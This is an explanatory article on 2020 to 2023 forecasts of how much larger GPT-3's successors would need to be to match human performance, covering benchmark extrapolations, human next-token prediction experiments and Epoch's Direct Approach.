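# Forecasts that GPT-3's successors would have to be far larger to match people, and how they turned out

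## GPT-3 and where it fell short of people in 2020

GPT-3 is a language model, a program that predicts how text continues. The American AI company OpenAI announced it in May 2020, and researchers and commentators soon tried to estimate how much bigger such a model would have to be to perform as well as a person. Their estimates ranged from about 100 times bigger to millions of times bigger, and some critics argued that making it bigger would never be enough. The answers differed partly because the forecasters used different methods and meant different things by "as well as a person". In 2020, GPT-3 already did better than people on some measures but no better than guessing on others.

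### Training a language model and measuring it

A language model processes text as tokens, each of which is a word or part of a word. For GPT-3, a 700-word text comes to roughly 1,000 tokens. The model receives tokens rather than letters, which makes some simple spelling tasks hard for it. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, tested whether the model could restore words spelled backwards (given "stcejbo", the answer is "objects"). GPT-3 succeeded in fewer than one case in 200.

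A parameter is one of the adjustable numbers in a model. The straight line y = ax + b has two, a and b, and fitting the line to data means finding good values for both. A model's size is its number of parameters, and GPT-3 has 175 billion. Model sizes vary so much that researchers compare them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, had 1.5 billion parameters, so GPT-3 was about 117 times larger, a little over two orders of magnitude.

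In 2020, GPT-3 had been through only pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. During this stage, the model receives a text and, at every position, assigns a probability to each possible next token. After "She put the cheese back in the", a good model gives a high probability to "fridge". The training software then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next, and repeats this over billions of tokens.

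The loss is the average error of these predictions, and lower is better. For a single token it is −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is 1 bit if p was 1/2 and 3 bits if p was 1/8, so the average over those two tokens is 2 bits. Perplexity restates a loss of L bits as 2^L. Here it is 4, meaning the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 4 equally likely tokens. (Some papers use natural logarithms and e^L, which give the same perplexity.) On the Penn Tree Bank, a standard collection of English text that predates the modern internet, GPT-3 reached a perplexity of 20.5 per word, compared with 35.8 for the best earlier result without special training. The loss fell only from about 5.2 bits to 4.4, so a small change in loss can mean a large change in perplexity.

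Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Brown and colleagues calculated it from the number of parameters and training tokens. For each token, the model does one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many operations, for a total of 6 per parameter per token. GPT-3 had 174.6 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training took 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP.

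Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 mainly with few-shot prompts, which contain solved examples, usually between 10 and 100, followed by an unsolved one. They did not change the model's parameters, whereas the usual method at the time, fine-tuning, trained a model further on thousands of examples of one task. A few-shot prompt for addition lists sums with their answers, such as 48 + 76 = 124, and ends with a sum that has no answer. On most multiple-choice tests, they counted the candidate answer with the highest probability as the model's choice.

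### Scores against people

GPT-3 was ten times larger than any earlier language model that used all its parameters on every token. OpenAI kept most of GPT-2's design and trained the new model on 300 billion tokens, or about 210 billion words. Filtered web pages supplied 60% of the tokens, and the rest came from a second set of web pages, books and Wikipedia. Someone who read 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need about 4,800 years to read that many words. Brown and colleagues counted the amount of text GPT-3 needed among its shortcomings, since people learn language from far less.

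They then ran GPT-3 through several dozen benchmarks, fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule. The results below are all few-shot.

| Test | What it asks for | GPT-3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | the best ending to a story or a set of instructions | 79.3% | people: 95.6% |
| Winogrande | which word an ambiguous pronoun refers to | 77.7% | people: 94.0% |
| CoQA | answers to a string of questions about a passage | 85.0 (F1, a measure of overlap with the right answer) | people: about 3 points higher |
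| SAT analogies | the pair of words with the same relation as a given pair | 65.2% | college applicants: 57% |
| ANLI, round 3 | whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or neither | 40.2% | guessing: 33% |
| WiC | whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | 49.4% | guessing: 50% |

Test questions can leak into training data taken from the web, and a bug in OpenAI's filter let some through. To measure the effect, Brown and colleagues rescored the model on the questions that shared no run of words with the training text. The HellaSwag score barely moved, at 79.2%, and Winogrande had no overlaps, so leaked questions don't explain the gaps between GPT-3 and people on those two tests. If anything, the few-shot scores favor the model. Brown and colleagues thought that giving a single example, or just an instruction, made for a fairer comparison with people, and on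 Winogrande GPT-3 got 73.2% with one example and 70.2% with none.

GPT-3 did poorly on most tasks that require comparing two sentences, including WiC and ANLI. Brown and colleagues tried several wordings for WiC without success. They suggested that the cause might be GPT-3's design, which processes text only from left to right, while such tasks favour looking back and forth between two passages. If so, a larger model of the same design might not do much better on them. GPT-3 also had trouble with questions about everyday physics, such as whether cheese will melt in the fridge.

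Smaller models could also score well when fine-tuned. T5, with at most 11 billion parameters, got 84.6% on Winogrande, about 7 points more than GPT-3, which was at least 16 times its size.

Benchmarks consist mostly of short questions, but some of GPT-3's most visible faults appeared when it wrote at length. Brown and colleagues reported that its samples sometimes repeated the same point within a document, lost coherence over long enough passages, contradicted themselves, and occasionally included irrelevant sentences or paragraphs. This was probably partly because GPT-3 could take in at most 2,048 tokens at a time, about 1,400 words, so anything earlier had no influence on what it wrote next. That limit cannot fully explain the faults, since a text can contradict itself within a page. Brown and colleagues also suspected that training on prediction alone would run into limits at any model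 size. They did not report how often the faults in long text occurred, so the frequency could not be plotted against model size.

### Eight sizes and the line through them

OpenAI trained seven smaller models alongside GPT-3, with the same number of tokens and nearly the same design, so most of the benchmark scores could be plotted against model size. Earlier research had found that the loss falls along a smooth curve as models grow (a scaling law). Brown and colleagues tested whether the curve held over three orders of magnitude in model size, and whether scores on language tasks improved as the loss fell. The curve held, with at most a slight bend, and most of the scores improved.

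| Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | HellaSwag | Winogrande |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 2.25 × 10²⁰ | 33.5% | 51.3% |
| 350 million | 6.41 × 10²⁰ | 43.1% | 52.6% |
| 760 million | 1.37 × 10²¹ | 51.3% | 57.5% |
| 1.3 billion | 2.38 × 10²¹ | 54.9% | 59.1% |
| 2.7 billion | 4.77 × 10²¹ | 62.9% | 62.6% |
| 6.7 billion | 1.20 × 10²² | 67.3% | 67.4% |
| 13 billion | 2.31 × 10²² | 71.3% | 70.0% |
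| 175 billion | 3.14 × 10²³ | 79.3% | 77.7% |

The questions and training data are the same in every row and little but the model's size changes, so it is natural to read each column as a function of size, with the human score as a target further along. When size is plotted on a logarithmic scale, the scores lie near a gentle curve that is easy to extend. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (Tamkin, Brundage and colleagues, 2021) summarises an October 2020 workshop on GPT-3, where one participant said that the growth of capabilities with scale "feels like a law of physics or thermodynamics". It also lists the limits of scaling as an open question, including whether size would bring causal reasoning and common sense or whether researchers would need other techniques.

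Several people extended the trend lines to larger models. An article on Dataversity, a website about data management, found that the lines reached human accuracy at 15 to 20 trillion parameters, about 100 times GPT-3's size. In the essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the independent writer Gwern Branwen estimated by eye that Winogrande would be solved by 10 trillion. The forum post *Predictions for GPT-N* went through the tests one by one and concluded that about half of the tested skills, including HellaSwag, would gain little from larger models. In another post, *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, Lukas Finnveden expected scores to follow an S-shaped curve that starts at the level of random guessing, climbs, and levels off near a ceiling.

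The scores are consistent with all of these readings. GPT-3 was 16.3 points behind people on both HellaSwag and Winogrande. On HellaSwag, the tenfold increase from 1.3 billion to 13 billion parameters added 16.4 points, but the thirteenfold increase to 175 billion added only 8.0. On Winogrande, the same increases added 10.9 and 7.7. The model size needed to match people is much smaller if extrapolated from the earlier slope than from the later one, and if the slope keeps shrinking, a model of any size may fall short. OpenAI also trained no models between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, so the later slope rests on only two points.

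Other tests showed no trend that could be extrapolated to larger models. The 13-billion-parameter model got two-digit addition and subtraction right about half the time, while GPT-3 scored 100% on the additions and 98.9% on the subtractions, a jump that nobody could have predicted from the smaller models' scores. On ANLI, every model smaller than GPT-3 scored at the level of guessing, so GPT-3's 40.2% was the only score above chance.

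All eight models in the table were trained on 300 billion tokens, so compute rose in proportion to parameters, and a model 100 times larger also used 100 times more compute. The results therefore could not show how training on more text would affect a model of a given size.

### Three meanings of "human-level"

People use "human-level" for three different comparisons, and GPT-3 stood in a different place on each.

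Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, had 60 people guess the next token (usually a word or part of a word) in random web pages, showing them the right one after each guess. Over 18,530 guesses, the players were right 29% of the time on average, and GPT-3 was right 56% of the time on the same data. GPT-Neo-125M, a model with only 125 million parameters, beat every player. Practice helped little, as the seven people who made more than 500 guesses each still scored between 26% and 32%. The unfamiliar way tokens split words may have handicapped the players, because the gap shrank considerably when the researchers kept only tokens that were whole words. The models might also have seen some of the pages in training, but a check on models similar to GPT-3 found almost no effect from that.

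GPT-3 did not need to be any larger to match people at predicting the next token. GPT-2 also beat people at prediction, yet they wrote more coherent text than it did. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a predictor has to weigh every token that might plausibly come next, including details that no reader cares about, while a writer has to find only one reasonable continuation. Skill at prediction and skill at writing can therefore differ greatly, and a forecast based on the first does not automatically apply to the second.

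A benchmark score is an easier target, since many tests come with a measured score for people, but a system can reach that score without matching people at much else. The AI Index (2021), an annual report from Stanford University, noted that systems had quickly reached human level on SuperGLUE, a suite of language tests that researchers had built because earlier systems had become too good for its predecessor. GPT-3 scored 71.8 on SuperGLUE, against 89.0 for the best fine-tuned system. A system that reaches human level on one test may still fall short of people on the next.

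In the remaining comparison, judges see human work and a model's work and try to tell them apart or choose the better one. This comes closest to what most people mean when they ask whether a machine writes as well as a person. GPT-3 already did well on short pieces. Readers who had to say whether a news article of about 200 words came from a person or from GPT-3 were right 52% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Branwen complained that standard benchmarks such as Winogrande showed nothing of the model's "hilarious and creative output". But the result depends on the length of the text and on who is judging, and in 2020 nobody had a series of such judgements on long work from which to project how large a model would need to be to match people.

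The 2020 forecasts therefore relied on the two numerical comparisons. The estimate of about 100 times GPT-3 came from benchmark scores, and the estimates in the millions came from next-word prediction.

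## Estimating the needed size from next-word prediction

A forecast based on next-word prediction needs a formula that links a model's loss to its training compute, and an estimate of the loss a person would get on the same text. Brown and colleagues published such a formula along with GPT-3. In 2020 nobody had properly measured human loss, so forecasters guessed it, and their results depended almost entirely on the guess.

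### The formula

Brown and colleagues plotted the loss of their eight models, and of six much smaller ones, against training compute. The points lay close to the curve

L = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

where L is the loss and C is the training compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations per second kept up for a whole day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. GPT-3 used 3,640 of them, which comes to 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP. Raising 3,640 to the power −0.048 gives 0.675, and multiplying by 2.57 gives a loss of 1.73. That figure is in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. One nat is 1.44 bits, so GPT-3's loss was 2.5 bits per token, a perplexity of about 5.7. (The perplexity of 20.5 on the Penn Tree Bank is per word, and on a different kind of text.)

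The exponent is small, so the loss falls slowly. Ten times the compute lowers it by about 10%, and a thousand times lowers it by 28%, to 1.24. Branwen made the thousandfold calculation for a hypothetical GPT-4 in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, and guessed that the curve would hold for another 100- to 1,000-fold increase in compute before the gains began to shrink faster.

By the same formula, lowering the loss from L₁ to L₂ takes (L₁/L₂)^20.8 times as much compute, because 1 divided by 0.048 is about 20.8.

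### Branwen's 2.2 million

In a forum discussion in 2020, Branwen used the formula to work out how much compute a model would need to predict text as well as a person. The calculation has three steps:

1. GPT-3's loss is 1.73.
2. People's loss is about half of that, or 0.86.
3. The equation 2.57 × (3,640 × x)^(−0.048) = 0.86 gives x = 2.2 million.

A model as good as a person would therefore need 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute, or about 7 × 10²⁹ FLOP. If all the extra compute went into making the model larger and the training text stayed at 300 billion tokens, the model would have nearly 4 × 10¹⁷ parameters.

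Branwen turned the multiple into dates in two ways. The first used the growth in compute for the largest AI projects, which had been doubling every 3.4 months. Branwen counted 22 doublings, which would take a little over six years, until around 2027, and called that "a little unlikely". The second used cost. GPT-3 cost roughly $5 million to train, so the larger model would have cost on the order of $10 trillion in 2020. The cost of reaching a fixed level of performance was halving every 16 months, so after 14 halvings, in 2038, the price would fall to about $1 billion. The first date is earlier because it depends on budgets continuing to grow very fast, rather than on the price falling that far. By the second calculation, the model would still cost about $400 billion in 2027.

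The second step is the weak point. Branwen inferred the human loss from LAMBADA, a test in which the model must use the preceding paragraph to supply the last word of a passage. GPT-2 had a perplexity of 8.6 on it. GPT-3 reached 3.0 without examples and 1.92 with them. OpenAI had estimated human perplexity at between 1 and 2, without giving a source, and Branwen thought it was much closer to 1. Branwen concluded that GPT-3 made about twice the error of a person, and that the gap was probably wider on text in general.

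OpenAI's range for human perplexity, 1 to 2, is too wide to support any particular multiple. A perplexity of 2 corresponds to a loss of 1 bit, GPT-3's 1.92 to 0.94 bits, and 1 to zero. GPT-3 had already passed people if their perplexity is 2, but no amount of compute would be enough if it is 1, because the loss given by the formula never reaches zero. LAMBADA also overstates human performance, since it includes only passages for which human readers had found the right word.

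The high power in the formula magnifies any error in the guess. The table shows how the answer changes with the assumed human loss.

| Human loss, compared with GPT-3's | Human loss (nats) | Compute needed, compared with GPT-3's | Compute needed (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% lower | 1.56 | 9 times | 3 × 10²⁴ |
| 25% lower | 1.30 | 400 times | 1.3 × 10²⁶ |
| 40% lower | 1.04 | 42,000 times | 1.3 × 10²⁸ |
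| 50% lower | 0.87 | 1.9 million times | 6 × 10²⁹ |
| 60% lower | 0.69 | 200 million times | 6 × 10³¹ |

The 50% row gives 1.9 million, and Branwen got 2.2 million only by rounding the human loss from 0.867 down to 0.86. That change of less than 1% in the assumed loss raised the estimate by more than 300,000 times GPT-3's compute. If the exponent were 0.040, halving the loss would take 34 million times the compute.

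Lukas Finnveden, who had made his own extrapolations from GPT-3's scores, called the estimate "pretty weird". Branwen took the gap between GPT-3 and people from LAMBADA but assumed that it would close at the pace of ordinary next-word prediction, although LAMBADA scores were improving much faster. Between GPT-2 and GPT-3 the loss on LAMBADA fell by about half, from 3.1 bits to 1.6, while the formula for web text gives a fall of about 20% for a hundredfold increase in compute. Finnveden thought that about 10²⁷ FLOP, roughly 3,000 times GPT-3's compute, might be enough if progress on tests like LAMBADA continued at its recent pace. If progress slowed to the pace of ordinary prediction, closing the gap on LAMBADA would take about 10³⁰ FLOP. Finnveden also noted that the human figure had no source and that Branwen had not allowed for the expected change in the scaling law at larger sizes. Branwen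 guessed that the curve would hold for at most three more orders of magnitude, but the estimate extends it by more than six.

### Bits and nats

*The Scaling Hypothesis* also mixes units. Branwen wrote that GPT-3 had halved GPT-2's loss, from about 3.3 to about 1.73. The first number is in bits, because it is the base-2 logarithm of GPT-2's perplexity of about 10, while the second is in nats, because it comes from the formula. In nats, the loss fell from 2.30 to 1.73, or 25%. By the formula, halving the loss would have taken almost two million times the compute, and GPT-3 was only 117 times larger than GPT-2. Even the 25% is rough, since the two losses come from different collections of text.

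The mix-up does not affect the 2.2 million figure, which depends only on the ratio between GPT-3's loss and a person's. It does affect what Branwen expected from the next model. Branwen assumed that a 50% fall in loss had produced all the differences between GPT-2 and GPT-3, and asked what another fall of about 30% would bring. The earlier fall was actually about 25%, so the step to the projected model would have been at least as large as the last one.

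### Shannon's estimates and Barnett's 2021 forecast

Other forecasters based their estimates of human-level prediction on the entropy of English, the unpredictability that remains even for a perfect predictor. The mathematician Claude Shannon estimated this entropy in the early 1950s, partly by having people guess the next character after seeing the previous 100. He put it at 0.6 to 1.3 bits per character.

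GPT-3's loss of 2.5 bits per token is a little under 0.6 bits per character, since a token covers about 4.3 characters (at 700 words per 1,000 tokens and about six characters per word, counting the space). On the Penn Tree Bank, where a word averages 5.6 characters, GPT-3's perplexity of 20.5 works out to 0.78 bits per character. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Branwen put people at about 0.7. By that estimate, GPT-3 was slightly ahead of people on web text and slightly behind on the Penn Tree Bank. Closing that gap would take about 9 times the compute, if the formula for web text applied to the Penn Tree Bank.

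Participants in the 2020 forum thread *Where is human level on text prediction* had already raised this possibility. One thought GPT-3 was "well into the superhuman realm" at prediction. The suggested reason was that much of the unpredictability of text lies in small regularities that a model can learn but that people ignore because they have little to do with anything people care about.

Matthew Barnett used Shannon's range in a forecast that left out compute. For his 2021 post *Forecasting progress in language models*, he collected the best published results on standard text collections, fitted straight lines to them over time, and noted when each line crossed 0.6 bits per character. The median date was June 2022 and the mean was December 2024, though the line for one collection didn't cross until 2034. Moving the threshold between 0.4 and 0.8 shifted the dates by a few years at most. Barnett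 concluded that human-level language models would probably arrive within a decade or two unless the trends broke.

At least one of the trends did break. In 2021 the forecasting site Metaculus asked its users, in *What will the state-of-the-art language modelling performance on One Billion Word be*, to predict the best perplexity on that collection in January 2022. They expected 21.4, and the result was 20.25. The best result was still 20.25 in February 2023, according to a second Metaculus question that counted only models trained on no other text. Shannon's lower figure corresponds to a perplexity of about 8 per word. By then, however, the collection was no longer a good measure of the largest models. Brown and colleagues had left it out of their tests because so much of it was in GPT-3's training data. The stalled record is therefore weak evidence about whether language models were still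 improving.

Barnett cited another human figure, a word-level perplexity of about 12, from a 2017 paper by Xiaoyu Shen and colleagues. GPT-3 scored 20.5 on the Penn Tree Bank, so by this figure the human loss would be about 18% lower than GPT-3's, and matching it would take about 60 times GPT-3's compute. Shlegeris and colleagues later traced the figure's origin. Shen and colleagues had asked people to rate sentences from 0 ("clearly inhuman") to 3 ("clearly human"), divided the number of 3s by the number of 0s, and fitted a curve to the results for the language models of the time. They then extended the curve far beyond the best of those models to the point where it met human writing. The 12 therefore came from sentence ratings rather than from people predicting words, and it was based on a different text collection than GPT-3's 20.5. Shlegeris and colleagues rejected it, and judged that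 OpenAI's figure for LAMBADA was probably an educated guess.

### Measuring people

In December 2022, Shlegeris and colleagues published their own measurements. Their guessing game could not give a human loss, because players picked only the most likely token and a loss depends on the probability given to every possible token. Nobody can write down probabilities for all 50,000 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, so the researchers estimated the human loss indirectly in a second experiment.

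The 54 participants saw a passage of up to 120 tokens from a web page, followed by two candidates for the next token. One was the real next token, and the other came from GPT-2-small, which has 117 million parameters. The participants rated their confidence in each candidate by choosing one of 11 levels between 1% and 99%. Someone who chose 80% for the first token considered it four times as likely as the second.

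These ratios are enough to recover a probability. If h(x) is the probability a person gives to token x, and y is the real next token, then

h(y) = 1 / Σ h(x)/h(y)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Most of the sum comes from the few likeliest tokens, so Shlegeris and colleagues sampled about 10 candidates per passage from GPT-2-small and weighted each one by how often that model would produce it. People might have exploited the fact that one candidate came from a model, so the researchers designed a scoring rule that rewarded players for giving their honest probabilities. They collected 1,640 comparisons on 120 passages and ran other language models through the same procedure, rounding the models' answers to the same 11 levels.

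People did worse than GPT-2-small at predicting the next token, though that model is about 1,500 times smaller than GPT-3. Shlegeris and colleagues did not claim to know human perplexity precisely. With so few samples, their method understates the loss of any predictor that differs a lot from GPT-2-small, by up to 0.5 bits in their tests on models. But some players found the scoring rule confusing, and people are bad at giving calibrated probabilities, which raises their measured loss even when they have a good sense of what comes next. The result did not change when they kept only the passages where the next token was a whole word, or when they repeatedly left out a random half of the players.

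Shlegeris and colleagues cite a 2022 study led by Ariel Goldstein that supports the same conclusion. The combined guesses of 50 people about the next word of a podcast were right 28% of the time, compared with 36% for GPT-2.

Branwen's estimate of 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute assumes that people's loss is half of GPT-3's, but on ordinary web text people's loss is evidently higher than GPT-3's. The formula then gives a multiple below 1, so a model would need less compute than GPT-3 to match people. Since skill at prediction is a poor guide to other skills, the remaining way to use the loss in a forecast was to find out how low it must be before a model can do a particular kind of work.

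### The Direct Approach

In 2023 Barnett proposed a way to find this out, after deciding that his earlier method had missed an important detail. A model whose loss equals the entropy of its text predicts as well as possible, and under the newer scaling laws that would take infinite compute. A useful target therefore has to be somewhat above the entropy. In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) based the target on how much text an expert judge must read to tell the model's writing from a person's. They wrote the report for Epoch, a research institute that studies trends in AI, and the method became known as the Direct Approach. It does not use people's skill at prediction, so the results of Shlegeris and colleagues do not count against it.

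Barnett and Besiroglu define a model's k-performance as the amount of text the judge needs to tell its writing from a person's. In their example, a grandmaster has to watch a chess program for 250 moves on average before being sure that it is not another grandmaster. Almost all games end sooner, and bad moves would have given the program away, so it must play about as well as a grandmaster. They summarize this as "indistinguishability implies competence". The converse does not hold, since a program can play Go far better than people and still be easy to tell apart from them. The compute needed to imitate people is therefore an upper bound on the compute needed to match them.

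The calculation begins by splitting the loss into two parts:

loss = H + D

H is the entropy of the human text, which no predictor can remove. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the extra error that comes from the model's probabilities being wrong. D also measures how easy the model is to detect. An ideal judge, who knows both the true probabilities and the model's, gains on average about D nats of evidence from each token. Suppose the judge starts out undecided, stops at a confidence of γ, and is equally likely to err in either direction. The average number of tokens needed is then about

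(2γ − 1) × ln(γ/(1 − γ)) / D

For 90% confidence the numerator is 1.76, so an ideal judge would need about 18 tokens to identify a model with a D of 0.1. Real judges miss most of the evidence. Barnett and Besiroglu assume that a real judge reasons like the ideal one but is slower by a constant factor, the slowdown, and multiply the number of tokens by this factor.

The link to compute comes from a revised scaling law that Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022:

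L = E + A/N^α + B/T^β

N is the number of parameters, T is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are fitted constants. Barnett and Besiroglu treat E, the floor that the loss approaches as N and T grow, as the entropy of the text, so D is the sum of the other two terms. By this formula, GPT-3's D was about 0.3 nats per token. The older formula has no such floor. If the floor is more than half of GPT-3's loss, no amount of compute would have reached Branwen's target.

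The method can be applied to a model that writes scientific papers. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model* (2023) puts the average paper at about 5,600 tokens and gives a middle estimate of 53 for the slowdown. To pass as human for 5,600 tokens to a judge 53 times slower than the ideal, the model needs a D of at most 53 × 1.76 / 5,600, or about 0.017 nats. GPT-3's D was about 18 times as large. If compute is split between parameters and text in the most efficient way, the formula gives a requirement of roughly 10³¹ FLOP, about 30 million times GPT-3's.

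The model would be only a few hundred times larger than GPT-3, because most of the extra compute would go into training on more text. It would need around 100,000 times as many training tokens. That is tens of thousands of times the nearly one trillion words that Brown and colleagues reported for Common Crawl, the web archive that supplied most of GPT-3's training data.

In *A proposed method for forecasting AI*, the post that introduced the method, Barnett himself gave a wider estimate of 10³⁰ to 10³⁵ FLOP with the methods of 2022, and called 10⁴⁰ FLOP a reasonable hard upper bound. He also wrote that the method would most likely turn out to be useless for forecasting.

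Epoch combined the requirement with projections of spending, chip prices and better training methods to estimate when companies could afford such a model. The forecast was for transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. The default settings gave a 57% chance by 2030 and 85% by 2050, with a median of 2029 and a middle 80% range of 2025 to 2084.

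Epoch made two adjustments to reach those dates. An early version of the estimate gave a 12% chance that transformative AI already existed, so Epoch updated it on the fact that training runs of about 10²⁵ FLOP had not produced such AI. Because the method yields an upper bound, Epoch also moved every requirement closer to 10²⁵ FLOP, using its judgement to shrink the distance on a logarithmic scale to 5/7 of its original value, which turns 10³² FLOP into 10³⁰.

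### How far the Direct Approach can be trusted

The Direct Approach has the same weakness as Branwen's estimate. In Hoffmann and colleagues' law, D is inversely proportional to about the 0.15 power of compute, so a model needs about three million times the compute to last ten times as long against the same judge. A judge who is ten times slower lowers the requirement by the same factor. Epoch took its figures for how long the model must last and how slow the judge is from a poll of its staff.

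| Assumption | Epoch's range | Resulting spread in the compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens the model must last | 2,000 to 222,000 (80% interval) | about 13 orders of magnitude |
| Slowdown of the human judge | 10 to 290 (15th to 85th percentile) | about 10 orders of magnitude |

Experiments could narrow the second range. Barnett and Besiroglu proposed one in which volunteers uncover a text word by word, stop when they are 90% sure who wrote it, and earn more for being both fast and well calibrated. In the meantime, Barnett suggested that readers estimate the slowdown by judging how long a text the models of the day could write without lapses. One commenter did this with ChatGPT, which seemed able to write a tweet easily but could only just manage a short blog post, and estimated a slowdown of 25 to 75.

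The tests of GPT-3's news articles offer a rough check. With a D of 0.3 and a slowdown of 53, a judge should be 90% sure after about 310 tokens, or 220 words. But readers of articles of about that length did barely better than guessing, so the slowdown for ordinary readers must be much larger than 53. A trained expert looking for signs of a machine would probably do better.

Sempere (2023), in *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, liked the approach but doubted that a constant slowdown describes how people judge. Judges who knew they updated too slowly could correct for it. They might also read some evidence the wrong way round, which is a different error from updating slowly. Sempere also gave the example of a model whose output is almost always perfect but occasionally contains an obvious error, like the badly drawn hands in AI-generated images. The derivation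 assumes that evidence builds up gradually until the judge just reaches the threshold, but one such error would carry the judge far past it.

A commenter on Barnett's post raised a more basic objection, that E is only the loss that one type of model can reach on one body of text, and need not equal the entropy of the language. Barnett agreed that a real model might never reach the entropy, partly because it can take in only a limited amount of text at once, but he did not think this was fatal. If E were 0.02 nats above the true entropy, D could never fall below 0.02, and a judge with a slowdown of 53 would always catch the model within about 4,700 tokens. That is less than one scientific paper, so no amount of compute would let the model write a whole paper undetected.

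Epoch also applied the law to scientific papers, although the law describes web text. *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* (2024) notes that standard scaling laws hold only for the kind of text the models trained on. Barnett had acknowledged the problem and said he had no data on scaling for scientific text. Other commenters doubted that papers were the right target. They argued that a model could imitate the existing literature very well without being able to add to it, and that most research involves experiments, which a model cannot do by predicting text. Barnett replied that he wanted to measure how hard it is to train a model that reasons reliably over long stretches of text. He conceded that transformative effects might not follow directly from that ability.

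The forecast also depends on how the scaling law is fitted. Epoch later tried to reproduce the constants published by Hoffmann and colleagues and found that they did not match the paper's data. In *Now this is forecasting* (2024), Convergence Analysis put Epoch's corrected constants into a version of the forecasting code, which moved the dates for transformative AI earlier. Varying the slowdown and the required length within ranges the group found plausible moved the median decades later.

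The assumptions about spending and methods have a similar influence on the dates. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* describes a run of Epoch's model with figures from a forecasting tournament that closed in October 2022. The results differed from Epoch's mostly because the forecasters had different expectations for spending and for improvements in training methods. The forecasters' own dates for transformative AI were much later than those the model produced from their figures, so they evidently did not think meeting the compute requirement would be enough.

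Branwen's estimate and the Direct Approach both predict a model's loss first and then use it to estimate the model's abilities. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) at Apple compared a similar two-step method for predicting benchmark scores with a simpler one that predicts the scores directly from training compute. The simpler method extrapolated better, because errors from the two steps tend to compound.

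## Estimating the needed size from benchmark scores

Four early forecasts extrapolated the benchmark scores of existing models to human level or beyond, which avoids having to guess how well people predict text. Their estimates of the needed size ranged from 1.4 trillion parameters on one test to more than 10¹⁸ on another, for the same family of models.

### Barba's 100 times

In *Are We a $1B Investment Away from General AI?* on Dataversity, Paul Barba estimated that a model would need 15 to 20 trillion parameters to match human accuracy. Barba got this figure by extending the trend lines for question answering, ambiguous pronouns, common sense and reading comprehension. Estimates of GPT-3's training cost ran from $4 million to $12 million. Assuming that cost rises in proportion to size, Barba estimated that training the larger model would cost $300 million to $1.3 billion. Such a model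 would be 86 to 114 times the size of GPT-3, so the same method gives slightly more, $340 million to $1.4 billion.

Cost rises in proportion to size only if the amount of training text stays the same. If the text grew as fast as the model, a model 100 times larger would cost 10,000 times as much. Barba also doubted there was enough text to keep scaling in the same way, and warned that small errors in the lines could change the answer by a factor of ten.

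GPT-3's published scores show how large those errors can be. A straight line fitted to the scores of all eight model sizes, with size on a logarithmic scale, reaches human accuracy at about 0.9 trillion parameters on HellaSwag and 8 trillion on Winogrande. A line through only the two largest models reaches it at 35 trillion and 43 trillion, respectively. Barba's range lies between the two sets of estimates. He thought a model of that size could plausibly pass the Turing test and do almost anything a human assistant does, but added that the benchmarks did not cover abilities such as complex programming, writing novels or strategic reasoning.

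### Finnveden's curves

Lukas Finnveden took more care over the method in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*. He did not plot scores against size, because the small models had trained on as much text as GPT-3. That made them better than they would have been with a sensible split of the same compute. A line drawn against size would therefore understate how much larger models gain. Finnveden plotted the scores against the loss and then converted the loss into compute:

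1. He put every score on a scale from 0, the result of guessing, to 1, the best possible result. Where a test had a human score, he set the best possible result about 5 points above it. On Winogrande, guessing gives 50% and the ceiling is about 99%, so GPT-3's 77.7% becomes (77.7 − 50) / (99 − 50), or 0.57.
2. He averaged the scores within each of 11 categories of test, and then averaged the categories. Ten of the tests were arithmetic, and their sudden jump at GPT-3's size would otherwise have made the whole trend seem to speed up.
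3. He fitted curves to the scores against the logarithm of the loss.
4. He used OpenAI's 2020 scaling law to work out the parameters and tokens that would produce each loss. Under that law, compute grows as the 1.74 power of size, so 10,000 times the compute pays for a model about 200 times larger.

The third step requires choosing a curve. A straight line must eventually fail because no score can pass 100%, and Finnveden expected straight lines to be too optimistic above 90%. An S-curve stays below 100%, but it is hard to tell where it starts to level off when few data points lie beyond its middle. Finnveden used S-curves that are steepest at a score of 50%. He considered them the more sensible median guess, but thought they were more likely to understate future scores than overstate them, because the data still looked straight and the S-curves soon bend.

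He concluded that near-perfect scores would take at least 1,000 times GPT-3's compute, which would have cost around $1 billion in 2020. If developers kept scaling without other improvements, he thought they would more likely than not reach such scores with 100,000 to 1 million times GPT-3's compute, for $100 billion to $1 trillion. By his scaling law, that much compute corresponds to a model with 130 to 490 trillion parameters, 750 to 2,800 times GPT-3's size. After allowing for better methods, possible shortages of text and cheaper hardware over the next five to ten years, he lowered the cost estimate to $1 billion to $10 billion.

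Finnveden's and Barba's answers differ partly because Barba looked for the point where the lines cross the human score, while Finnveden looked for the point where almost every test is close to its ceiling.

### Caballero and Neal's slides

The highest estimate came from Ethan Caballero and Brady Neal's slides, *Neural Scaling Laws*. They estimated that a model would need more than 100,000 times as many parameters as GPT-3, or over 17,500 trillion, to score 100% on every benchmark in Brown and colleagues' paper. In the scaling law they used, the best model size grows as the 0.73 power of compute, so the model would need about 7 million times GPT-3's compute, or 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

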